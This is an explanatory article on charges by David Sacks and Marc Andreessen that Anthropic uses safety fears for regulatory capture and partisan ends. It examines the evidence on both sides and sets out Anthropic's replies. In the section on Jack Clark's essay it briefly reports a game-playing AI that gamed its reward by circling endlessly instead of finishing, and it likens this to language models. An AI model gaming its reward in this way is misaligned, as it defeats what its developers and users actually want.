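# Accusations that Anthropic and AI safety groups are partisan and seek regulatory capture

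## The parties to the dispute and the ideas behind it

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude AI models and campaigns for AI safety laws. Since October 2025, officials in Donald Trump's second administration and several prominent technology investors have accused it of exaggerating the dangers of AI to win rules that favour it, bringing progressive politics into its work, and siding with the Democratic Party. Some of them have made the same accusations against the wider AI safety movement and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. Anthropic rejects the accusations. During the same period, there has been a political fight over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI, and since early 2026 Anthropic has also been in a dispute with the Pentagon.

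### Anthropic and its accusers

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. It is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh the company's stated mission against shareholders' returns, but not to give up those returns. Martin Cid Magazine gives Anthropic's mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

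Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to the prospectus for its public share sale, as reported in *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Its seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a single special share. The sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

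In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that perhaps no single insurer could cover an AI catastrophe. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation* quotes a starker phrase, "catastrophic existential risks to humanity". Such passages are weak evidence of either sincerity or cynicism, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to avoid being sued by shareholders over an omission. But Anthropic has also issued warnings of this kind for years outside any prospectus, and the combination explains much of the suspicion. When a company asks for rules on a product it sells, either its beliefs or its interests could explain the request, and the request alone doesn't show which.

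David Sacks made the accusation famous. He was an early executive at PayPal, founded the workplace network Yammer and co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He gave nearly $70,000 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016, but in 2024 he hosted a fundraiser for Trump that brought in around $12 million. From January 2025 he advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, a post the press called "czar". He was a special government employee, which limited his service to 130 days a year and let him keep business interests. Reuters reported that he left the post on 26 March 2026 and told an interviewer it was because his time in that status had run out. He still co-chairs the president's council of outside advisers on science and technology. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser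 on AI, and quoted him as saying of public fear of the technology, "I think this is becoming a panic."

Among the investors who share his view, Marc Andreessen has written the most. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large stakes in technology startups. In June 2023 he published an essay of nearly 7,000 words telling people to stop "freaking out" about AI (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). In March 2026 the White House named him, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia to the council that Sacks co-chairs, according to The Daily Signal. His firm also helps fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until June 2026, was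 previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a financial stake in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's criticism, runs a competing AI company. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic, is a partner at a firm that has invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Citing an opponent's financial interest is therefore a weaker argument here than it might be elsewhere, because every side can do it.

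### AI safety, effective altruism and accelerationism

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Its practitioners worry chiefly about loss of human control, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it, and catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses a capable system to do something like make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Some of the work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how training shapes their behaviour and building tools to monitor them. Some is political, such as drafting laws that require developers to publish safety plans or report accidents. Outsiders often confuse AI safety with work on racial or gender bias in software, which has different origins and draws more openly on progressive ideas of fairness. The accusers use "woke AI" to describe AI systems or rules that they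 say carry progressive politics, and the term can cover both kinds of work.

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Early followers compared charities by measures such as the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. Some of them then applied the same arithmetic to rare disasters. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. If few people are working on the problem, an extra dollar may also do more good there than in a crowded field. Reasoning like this led EA donors to become large funders of AI safety. Critics can dispute several steps, most obviously the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody knows how to measure. But the argument doesn't depend on a view about taxes, immigration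 or race, and a person can worry about AI without accepting it.

Accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as possible, with few legal limits. Andreessen emphasizes the benefits. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast about his essay, he argued that AI can greatly amplify human abilities, that open markets rather than regulation should shape it, and that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. On this view, caution delays cures and wealth. Sacks has put more emphasis on rivalry with China, which he thinks is the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States. Accelerationists call their opponents "doomers", a hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe.

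Their own label fits some of them loosely. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they were so worried, and to stop asking for anything in return. He also said that product liability should discipline AI developers. Product liability makes a company pay after its product has hurt someone, whereas under the approval regime that Sacks opposes, a regulator decides beforehand whether the company may release the product. So his quarrel with the safety movement is partly about speed and partly about who decides when to slow down.

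### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the shaping of public rules to serve a regulated firm or industry instead of the public. The best-known source of the idea is the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although the article never uses the phrase. Stigler proposed that regulation is a product like any other, with suppliers and buyers, whereas many economists of the time assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits most from it, though regulation may also be "thrust upon it".

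On this account, the state can offer businesses the use of its power to coerce. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese list four things that businesses seek in return for political support: subsidies, control over who may enter the market, rules that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Businesses usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers can claim subsidies too. A barrier can be obvious, such as a required licence to fly a route, or less noticeable, such as a clause that exempts existing firms from a new requirement and leaves later arrivals to bear the cost.

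Stigler argued that democracies adopt rules that favor particular firms because the costs are spread across many people and the gains go to a few. A voter who loses a few dollars a year to a bad rule has little reason to study it, but a firm that stands to gain millions has a strong reason to, and it can offer politicians donations, jobs and help in getting out the vote.

Stigler's evidence for his thesis was weak. He found that American states in the 1930s set tighter limits on truck weights where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese relay a public-interest explanation that fits the pattern equally well. States with long railway hauls may have been thinly populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there and looser limits were sensible policy. They add that Stigler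 assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one, and that later events counted against his claim that regulation "as a rule" serves the regulated industry. Congress and the agencies deregulated airlines and trucking, and government imposed environmental and consumer rules that industry had fought.

Later economists kept the basic idea but made a weaker claim. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 model, regulators balance the support of all the groups that care about a rule, and no single industry gets everything it wants. A 2022 post on the blog Conversable Economist describes a gradual version, in which a law constrains firms at first and they turn it to their advantage over the years. These accounts are a reason to ask who gains and who loses from a regulation, though they don't prove that regulation is bad, as the same post points out.

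Under this definition, a case for capture against Anthropic must show both that a rule helps the company and that the public does worse under the rule than without it. Showing the benefit to Anthropic is not enough, since a rule can help a company and the public together. Stigler also wrote about industries that acquire their own regulation, but according to Nolan, Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring more transparency from leading developers. The charge therefore has to be that one firm is using the law against its competitors, which is possible but different from an industry writing its own rules.

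Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* added the part of the theory that Anthropic's critics use most. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. When he reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, he had expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would succeed. He named his explanation after two groups that supported Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores for the day. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed the competition once a week. The Baptists gave the laws a respectable public reason, and regulators were content because the rule was easy to administer.

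Andreessen (2023) titled a section of his essay "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". According to SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, his Baptists are people who spread what he calls a moral panic, and his bootleggers are people who take advantage of it. Sacks in effect accuses Anthropic of making the Baptists' arguments in order to take advantage of the panic, as a bootlegger would.

The analogy is a good one, but it proves less than its users sometimes suppose. Yandle himself, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". His Baptists are sincere and need not conspire with the bootleggers, and the bootleggers' profit is not evidence of whether Sunday drinking does harm. Yandle also observed that regulation relieves some people and burdens others, so reforming it does the same in reverse. Investors in young AI companies stand to gain if legislatures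 leave those companies alone, so the opponents of a rule may include bootleggers too.

### Three separate accusations

The charges against Anthropic usually arrive in a bundle. They are easier to judge apart.

The commercial accusation is that Anthropic supports rules that serve its own interests. In a post on 14 October 2025, Sacks accused the company of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and damaging startups (quoted in Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The ideological accusation is that Anthropic's safety work and models carry progressive politics. Krishnan made a similar claim about the whole field that week, when he described effective altruists and the AI safety lobby as traditional allies of the left. The partisan accusation is that Anthropic acts for the Democrats. Critics who make it point to people and money. For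 example, The Information reported that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staffers aggravated Trump officials working on AI.

Any one of the commercial, ideological and partisan accusations could be true while the other two are false. Only the commercial accusation would be true of a developer that lobbies for an expensive licence because it can afford the lawyers and its smaller rivals can't, if its model is politically neutral and its managers give equally to both parties. Only the ideological accusation would be true of a developer whose model has picked up a left-wing slant from its training text, if the company stays out of elections and supports only rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors. Only the partisan accusation would be true of a company whose executives work hard to elect Democrats out of dislike for Trump, if its model answers political questions evenly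 and the laws it favours bring it no advantage.

Each accusation also needs its own kind of evidence. The text of a law and its costs to different firms bear on the commercial accusation. Tests of how a model answers political questions bear on the ideological one, at least for products, and records of donations, hires and campaign spending bear on the partisan one. People can go wrong when they use evidence for one accusation to support another. For example, the Biden-era hires might show loyalty to a party, or they might show that a company wanted expertise about government. Hiring for expertise would fit the commercial accusation, but an innocent company would do it too.

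The accusations can support one another. A firm might help Democrats because it expects them to pass rules it profits from, which would give its partisan conduct a commercial motive. But anyone who claims that link has to show it. Whether advanced AI is dangerous is a separate question, and proving or disproving all three accusations against Anthropic would not answer it.

### Chronology

- **2021:** Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic.
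- **6 June 2023:** Andreessen publishes his essay against fear of AI.
- **15 August 2025:** Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz helps to fund, forms.
- **14 October 2025:** Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture.
- **21 October 2025:** Dario Amodei publishes a statement disputing "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies.
- **9 March 2026:** Anthropic's court case against the Department of Defense begins in California.
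- **26 March 2026:** Sacks leaves his post as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

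## The case made by David Sacks and accelerationist investors

### Jack Clark's essay

Sacks made his accusation in reply to an essay by Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic and runs its policy work. Clark gave it as a talk at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter on 13 October 2025.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls being scared as a child by shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair or a lampshade when he switched on the light. He argues that when people switch on the light with AI, they find that the creatures are there. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and says some people are spending huge sums to persuade the public otherwise.

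Clark is optimistic mostly in the sense that he expects AI to keep getting more capable, because for a decade he has watched it improve whenever developers gave it more computing power. His fear comes from the same decade. In 2016, when he and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published a post about a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program earned more points by circling through the same target than by finishing the race, so it kept circling, setting the boat on fire each time, and never finished. Clark thinks current language models have the same problem, since developers train them on rewards that only roughly match what people want. He adds that AI systems have begun to write parts of the software used to build their successors.

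The policy section of the essay is short and names no bill. Clark wants AI companies to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urges the public to demand data on jobs, users' mental health and misbehaving models. "Force us to publish details on this," he writes about the last of these. The passage most useful to his critics comes slightly earlier, where he writes that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He expects such a crisis and wants transparency rules in place before it arrives. A suspicious reader can take this as a company's chief of policy explaining how fear can be used to pass laws, although anyone who believed an emergency was coming would say the same.

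### Sacks's posts of October 2025

In his 14 October post accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). This is a claim about Anthropic's influence as well as its motives, since it implies that states would be regulating AI much less without the company.

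That claim seems too strong. Anthropic did back California's SB 53 when the other major laboratories did not. But many state AI bills deal with deepfakes, hiring software or chatbots that children use, and legislators hardly needed a company's warnings about loss of control to think of those. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that Anthropic helped to pass the laws aimed at the largest developers.

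The day after the post, Lee argued in his Bloomberg column that Anthropic's principles had made it a White House target. Sacks answered that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, according to Fortune (2025). He said Anthropic's strategy was "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). His examples included Amodei's comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord". Crypto News Navigator quotes him telling the company not to "whine to the media" when "all we've done is articulate a policy disagreement".

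This denial is fairly convincing for October 2025, because an official who wanted to punish a supplier would not normally cite its access to government customers as something to be proud of. Still, Sacks was the president's adviser on AI, and a company he named in public could reasonably hear more than an opinion. The denial became less convincing on 27 February 2026, when Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, which went beyond a policy disagreement.

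Sacks made the political accusation most fully on 20 October, after Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor, wrote that Anthropic was "one of the good guys". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes his reply, which called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" ("lawfare" means using lawsuits as a political weapon). Sacks said the real issue was that Anthropic had an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through "Blue states" (those run by Democrats, such as California). He also brought up the company's hiring of Biden's AI staff and its links to three Democratic donors: Hoffman; Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who had joined Anthropic's board that year; and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that by November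 he was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

404 Media takes Sacks's phrase "Backdoor Woke AI" to refer both to Anthropic's support for SB 53 and to its opposition to a clause in Trump's 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety protocols, which has no obvious connection to race or gender. On this reading, Sacks's objection is that Anthropic helped preserve states' power to regulate AI. If no federal law blocks state AI rules, Democratic legislatures can pass their own, including laws against "algorithmic discrimination" such as the one Colorado adopted in 2024. A developer that fears being sued under such a law might adjust its model's answers as a precaution, and since it sells one model to the whole country, users in Texas would get the adjusted answers too.

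This is coherent as a complaint about consequences, since Anthropic could bear some blame for bias rules it never requested. But to show an agenda, Sacks would need evidence that Anthropic wanted those rules. Opposing a ten-year ban on all state AI law isn't such evidence, because someone who cared only about catastrophic risk would have opposed it too.

### The investors' grievance

By then, investors had been making the commercial part of the case for more than two years. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) defined the bootleggers of AI as chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by startups and open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify. He wrote that even when the reformers, whom he called Baptists, are sincere and right, the bootleggers use them as cover and get what they want.

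Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, as a precedent. Reformers had wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". He says the big banks took over the process and are now much larger. The example shows at most that a reform can fail to shrink the firms it was aimed at. American banking had been consolidating since the 1980s, and the largest banks' growth after 2010 could have many causes besides the law.

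In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) covered, he was more specific about how a cartel would work. He said that just to be in the AI business, a company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" and would have to hire many people out of government and work through compliance checklists. The remark about hiring explains why the accusers make so much of the former Biden officials at Anthropic, since they see a developer that recruits regulators as acting like a member of a cartel.

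Andreessen also questioned the sincerity of people who warn that AI might kill everyone while they build it. He suspected these developers of confessing guilt in order to claim importance, and advised readers to "watch their actions, not their words". Any safety-minded developer has to explain the mismatch between the warnings and the work. But the mismatch doesn't settle whether they are sincere, because a person who thinks others will build the technology anyway may decide it is better to be among the builders.

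In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen (2023) listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, and named regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels among the enemies. He also argued that slowing AI causes deaths by delaying medicines and safer cars, and called those deaths "a form of murder". A rule that its supporters expect to add only modest legal fees can therefore look monstrous to an accelerationist, who also counts the patients it might harm. But Andreessen does not estimate how long any particular rule would delay any particular treatment, and without an estimate his argument applies equally to a ten-page disclosure form and a ban.

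### The meeting of May 2024

The grievance became personal after Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz met senior staff in Joe Biden's White House in May 2024. Andreessen said on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* that December that the officials had told them AI startups were "not going to be allowed to exist". By his account, they said that AI would belong to "two or three big companies" with close ties to the government, which would protect them from competition and dictate what they did. He gave Joe Rogan a similar account. When Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, he answered, "You go endorse Donald Trump!" (Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*). He had previously supported Democrats for president, from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016 (The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with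 Trump*).

On 1 March 2026, two days after Trump's order against Anthropic, Sacks revived the story by replying "True" to a clip of the Weiss interview. He then asked his readers to guess where those Biden staffers had gone to work "as soon as the admin was over"; the answer was Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media watchdog, counted nearly 60 million views and wrote that the officials behind the plan now worked for the company. This version of the charge is serious because it says that the people who designed a government-run cartel took jobs with one of its intended members.

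Andreessen's account of what the officials said is the testimony of one participant, and TechCrunch (2024) noted that it did not know whom he had met or how they would remember the conversation. Horowitz's version is milder. In July 2024, two months after the trip, he complained that the Biden White House thought it knew that startups would not be important and "that only a few companies will be able to field big models" (reprinted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*). Horowitz was describing a forecast he considered arrogant, while Andreessen, telling the story later, described a prohibition. Andreessen's account in the Rogan interview includes both, with the officials saying that startups have no way to succeed and then that they will not permit it.

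Ben Buchanan, who was Biden's special adviser on AI, heard Andreessen's account played back to him in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He said that he had met Andreessen once and that they had talked about startups and competition. He didn't directly say whether anyone had spoken the words Andreessen remembers. He pointed to the administration's record instead:

- Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a long section on competition.
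- The rules on government purchasing told agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors.
- A report in July 2024 found no evidence yet that justified restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

The open-weight report is the hardest item to reconcile with Andreessen's account. He remembers officials saying that the days of people writing code and releasing it on the internet were over, but about two months later the same administration declined to restrict the practice. However, he says the officials were describing plans for a second term, which Biden never had, so the record of the first term can't refute him.

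Buchanan did agree with part of what Horowitz had heard. He said the cost of training large models pushes the industry towards big companies, but he thought the administration had worked against that pressure. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also disputed Andreessen's account and denied hearing of any such plan in his own meetings with officials.

All of these witnesses have a stake in the dispute. Andreessen invests in startups, and Altman runs a company that the alleged plan would have protected. Klein introduced Buchanan as someone with no connection to an AI laboratory, but Anthropic later hired him, along with Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, two other Biden officials who had worked on AI. The most probable explanation is that someone in the White House predicted a market of two or three giant companies and spoke of supervising them closely, and that Andreessen,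 who had been writing about cartels for a year, took this as a threat. The earliest account is also the mildest, which is consistent with that explanation, though he may have heard exactly what he says he heard. Either way, Sacks's addition needs separate proof. Buchanan's meeting with Andreessen doesn't show that he devised a plan to abolish startups, and his later job at Anthropic is no evidence that the plan existed.

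### The argument step by step

The posts, essays and interviews contain an argument that does not depend on the May 2024 meeting. Nobody on the accusers' side has set it out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Warnings from AI companies make voters and legislators more afraid of AI. (Empirical.)
2. Legislators who are more afraid pass more rules, or stricter ones. (Empirical.)
3. Much of the cost of obeying those rules is fixed, so that a small company pays nearly as much as a large one. (Empirical.)
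4. Fixed costs close some small companies and discourage people from founding others, which leaves the large ones with fewer rivals. (Empirical.)
5. Anthropic is one of the large companies, and what it gains from having fewer rivals exceeds its own costs. (Empirical.)
6. Anthropic issues its warnings at least partly for the sake of that gain. (Empirical, but about motives.)
7. The public loses more from weaker competition and slower progress than it gains in safety. (Partly empirical, partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.)

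The conclusion is that Anthropic is running a strategy of regulatory capture based on fear.

The arithmetic behind the fixed-cost argument is sound. A large company can want a rule that costs it money if the rule also keeps rivals away. If a law costs every developer $2 million a year in lawyers, audits and paperwork, a startup with sales of $10 million spends a fifth of its revenue on compliance, while a developer with sales of $20 billion spends 0.01%. If the law also keeps away a rival that would have taken one in a thousand of the larger developer's customers, that developer keeps $20 million in sales.

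Complying with real rules may not cost that much. The Biden administration required the leading laboratories to share the results of their safety tests with the government, and Buchanan said that some of their chief executives estimated this would take one employee a day. He also said it was "simply not true" that the laboratories had asked for the requirement, since they hadn't known it was coming and weren't all happy about it. SB 53 requires more, but only companies with over $500 million in annual revenue have to publish safety protocols, which exempts nearly every startup that Sacks wants to protect.

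The accusers can reasonably reply that once a legislature has set up a regulatory system, it can lower the threshold after the next scare. Venture capitalists also invest in companies that they hope will cross the threshold. If they expect heavy rules above it, they will pay less for shares today, and some startups will never find funding. This makes the premise about rivals harder to test, because the startups that matter most to the argument were never founded.

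If Buchanan is right about the cost of training, a handful of companies might dominate the market even without regulation. The accusers need to show that rules add to the concentration that computing costs already produce, and they can't separate the two causes by counting the surviving competitors.

The argument depends less on Anthropic's motives than Sacks's language suggests. His words "strategy" and "fear-mongering" imply that Anthropic is insincere, but the claim of commercial harm doesn't require this. As Andreessen saw, if fear leads to rules and rules protect incumbents, an honest Anthropic does the same damage as a cynical one. Proving Anthropic's sincerity, if that is possible, would therefore not refute most of the argument.

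The two camps disagree most about whether regulation would benefit the public. Andreessen is confident that the public would lose because he thinks the main danger is imaginary. In his June 2023 essay, he writes that AI is mathematics that people own and control, and that the idea that it might decide to kill anyone is a "category error". He also calls the fear unscientific because, he says, those who hold it can't say what observation would prove them wrong. If he is right, almost any loss of competition is too much. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent could accept every premise about costs and rivals and still want the rules, much as people accept expensive licensing for nuclear plants although it keeps small firms out of the business. Andreessen's example of Dodd-Frank doesn't rule this out, since he complains that the law failed to achieve what reformers wanted,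 and they may still have been right to want it.

### State laws and China

Sacks's remark about blue states also raises an objection about democratic representation. A developer can't easily sell one model in California and another in Ohio, so it tends to build for the strictest large state. California, where about one in nine Americans live, has a Democratic legislature. Other Americans use products shaped by California's laws but have no vote there, so a Republican in Ohio may fairly question why California should set the rules.

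The strength of this argument depends on the law. A state that dictates what a model may say is in effect legislating for everyone, while a state that requires a company to publish its safety plan changes much less for users elsewhere, who can read the plan or ignore it. Texas and Utah, both under Republican control, have also passed AI laws, so the influence doesn't run only from Democratic states to Republican ones.

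The objection about China is that rules like California's would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all, because the Communist Party would use the technology to control its population at home and export that system abroad. He borrows his policy from Ronald Reagan: "We win, they lose." On this view, if the race is close, even a small delay in America could decide it.

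The argument about competition with China also depends on how many weeks a given rule would delay AI developers, a figure the accusers leave out. A regulator that had to approve each model before release could hold one back for months, whereas lawyers can handle a duty to publish documents while engineers continue training. The argument therefore has real force against the approval regime that Sacks opposes and much less against a transparency law. It also supports policies that he and Anthropic disagree about. Amodei has cited the same rivalry in arguing for stricter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

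### What the accusers stand to gain

As technology investors, Sacks and Andreessen would both profit from light regulation. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has backed the AI developers xAI, Mistral and Character.AI. In *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026) reported for Bloomberg that the firm has $90 billion in assets. They also reported that top White House officials regularly call its chief lobbyist before anyone else outside government when a decision might affect AI companies' plans. The firm says it built its political operation so that incumbents and their idealistic allies could not shut startups out.

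404 Media acknowledged that many critics of the AI industry share Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic, but said the argument would be more compelling from someone else, since he and Musk had found a better way to shape the rules by working for the president. That is a fair comment on hypocrisy, but it doesn't answer the argument, because a law's fixed costs are the same no matter who points them out.

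A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take his word for something. People can check what SB 53 costs a startup without trusting Andreessen, but his account of what an unnamed official told him in a private meeting is only as reliable as his candour and memory.

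## Anthropic's replies

### Clark and Hoffman

Anthropic at first treated the quarrel as a misunderstanding. According to Gizmodo, Jack Clark told Sacks on X that working with startups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the need for a federal standard, and that it would "love" to work with the administration. He told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration "in many areas", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark did not address the charge of fear-mongering in either remark.

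Reid Hoffman's defence on 20 October was warmer but helped the company less. He listed Anthropic with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as companies trying to deploy AI "thoughtfully, safely", and contrasted them with unnamed laboratories whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". 404 Media took this as a jab at xAI, which is run by Elon Musk, a close associate of Sacks. Hoffman was also a major Democratic donor, and his firm had invested in Anthropic. Sacks ended the first part of his reply with "All we needed to know", and Musk added "Indeed." Hoffman answered that Sacks obviously hadn't read the post, as Nolan reported.

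The endorsement is poor evidence about Anthropic's politics. A company doesn't choose who praises it, and Hoffman had praised three of its competitors in the same sentence. But it let Sacks move from an argument about startups, which required facts about costs, to one about who Anthropic's friends were.

### The statement of 21 October 2025

The next day, Amodei (2025) answered the criticism at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, without naming Sacks.

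He started with Anthropic's work for the government. In July the Pentagon had awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement to develop prototypes for national security. Federal agencies could buy Claude for $1, and it ran on classified networks through the data company Palantir. The government would be unlikely to choose a "foe of the Trump administration" for such work. But Sacks had cited Claude's approval for government use a few days earlier to show that he wasn't persecuting anyone, so both men were relying on much the same facts. The contracts were also weak evidence of goodwill, since Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over terms within five months.

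Amodei then listed points of agreement. Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, a programme for American leadership in AI, and had supported his efforts to expand energy supply. Amodei had talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, and colleagues had gone to White House events on healthcare and education. 404 Media called this grovelling. Most of it required no sacrifice from Anthropic, though its support for expanding energy supply was probably sincere, because its data centres need electricity.

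On hiring, he wrote that every major AI company recruits policy experts from both parties, and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior former Trump officials. He gave no numbers and didn't discuss the former Biden officials Sacks had complained about.

He described the dispute over the 2025 budget bill as a disagreement about "a single proposed amendment", the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had removed by 99 votes to 1. He objected that the moratorium would have blocked state action and put no federal rule in its place. He said Anthropic preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had backed California's SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

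This is less similar to Sacks's position than it sounds. Both men prefer one national rule to fifty state rules, but Sacks wants a light one. A company can support a national rule and still ask Congress to make it stricter than anything California has passed.

Amodei answered the charge of harming startups by saying that SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

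The argument about customers applies only to startups that pay Anthropic to build on Claude, such as a company that makes a legal research tool. It doesn't cover companies that train competing models and take business from Anthropic. A developer could want as many toolmakers as possible and no new rivals, which is roughly what Andreessen's theory of an AI cartel predicts. Only the exemption addresses the concern about would-be rivals.

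Amodei answered the objection that state laws would hand China the lead by saying that selling advanced American chips to China was a far bigger danger. He named two Republican senators who agreed, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales of its services to firms under Chinese control, and that it had given up significant revenue to do so. That restriction is better evidence of conviction than attending a summit, because it cost Anthropic money. His support for chip controls is weaker evidence, since they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

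Finally, Amodei denied that Claude was "uniquely politically biased", citing tests by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and by Stanford researchers. He conceded that no company's model is balanced in every reply. His denial is modest because it would be true even if all the leading models leaned left to a similar degree, which would still give conservative users grounds for complaint.

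Amodei did not mention Clark's essay, effective altruism, the Democratic donors Sacks had named the day before, or his own comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord". He could reasonably have answered the point about donors by saying that an investor's party doesn't determine what a company lobbies for. The Trump remark was harder to address, because either standing by it or retracting it would have dominated the coverage.

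### "Policy over politics"

Amodei called his approach "policy over politics". Anthropic would judge each proposal separately, say so when it agreed, and offer an alternative when it didn't, whichever party was in power. He cited Vice President JD Vance to show that this was possible under Trump. Asked in effect whether AI was good or bad, Vance had said, "The answer is probably both", and added that policy should maximise the good and minimise the bad. Amodei wrote that this "perfectly captures our view".

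Quoting Vance was a clever choice, because he outranked Sacks and nobody in the White House could easily call him a doomer. But the quotation is so general that Andreessen could have agreed with it. Vance had also made the commercial accusation before Sacks aimed it at Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, recalls that as a senator in July 2024 Vance worried aloud about "preemptive overregulation attempts" that would entrench the established technology companies. Vance and Amodei agreed that AI could do harm, but that did not change the dispute over regulation.

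Axios described the statement as damage control in which Anthropic kept to positions it had always held. This consistency makes the statement more credible as an account of the company's views. It also means Sacks received no concession on state laws, which he had objected to most.

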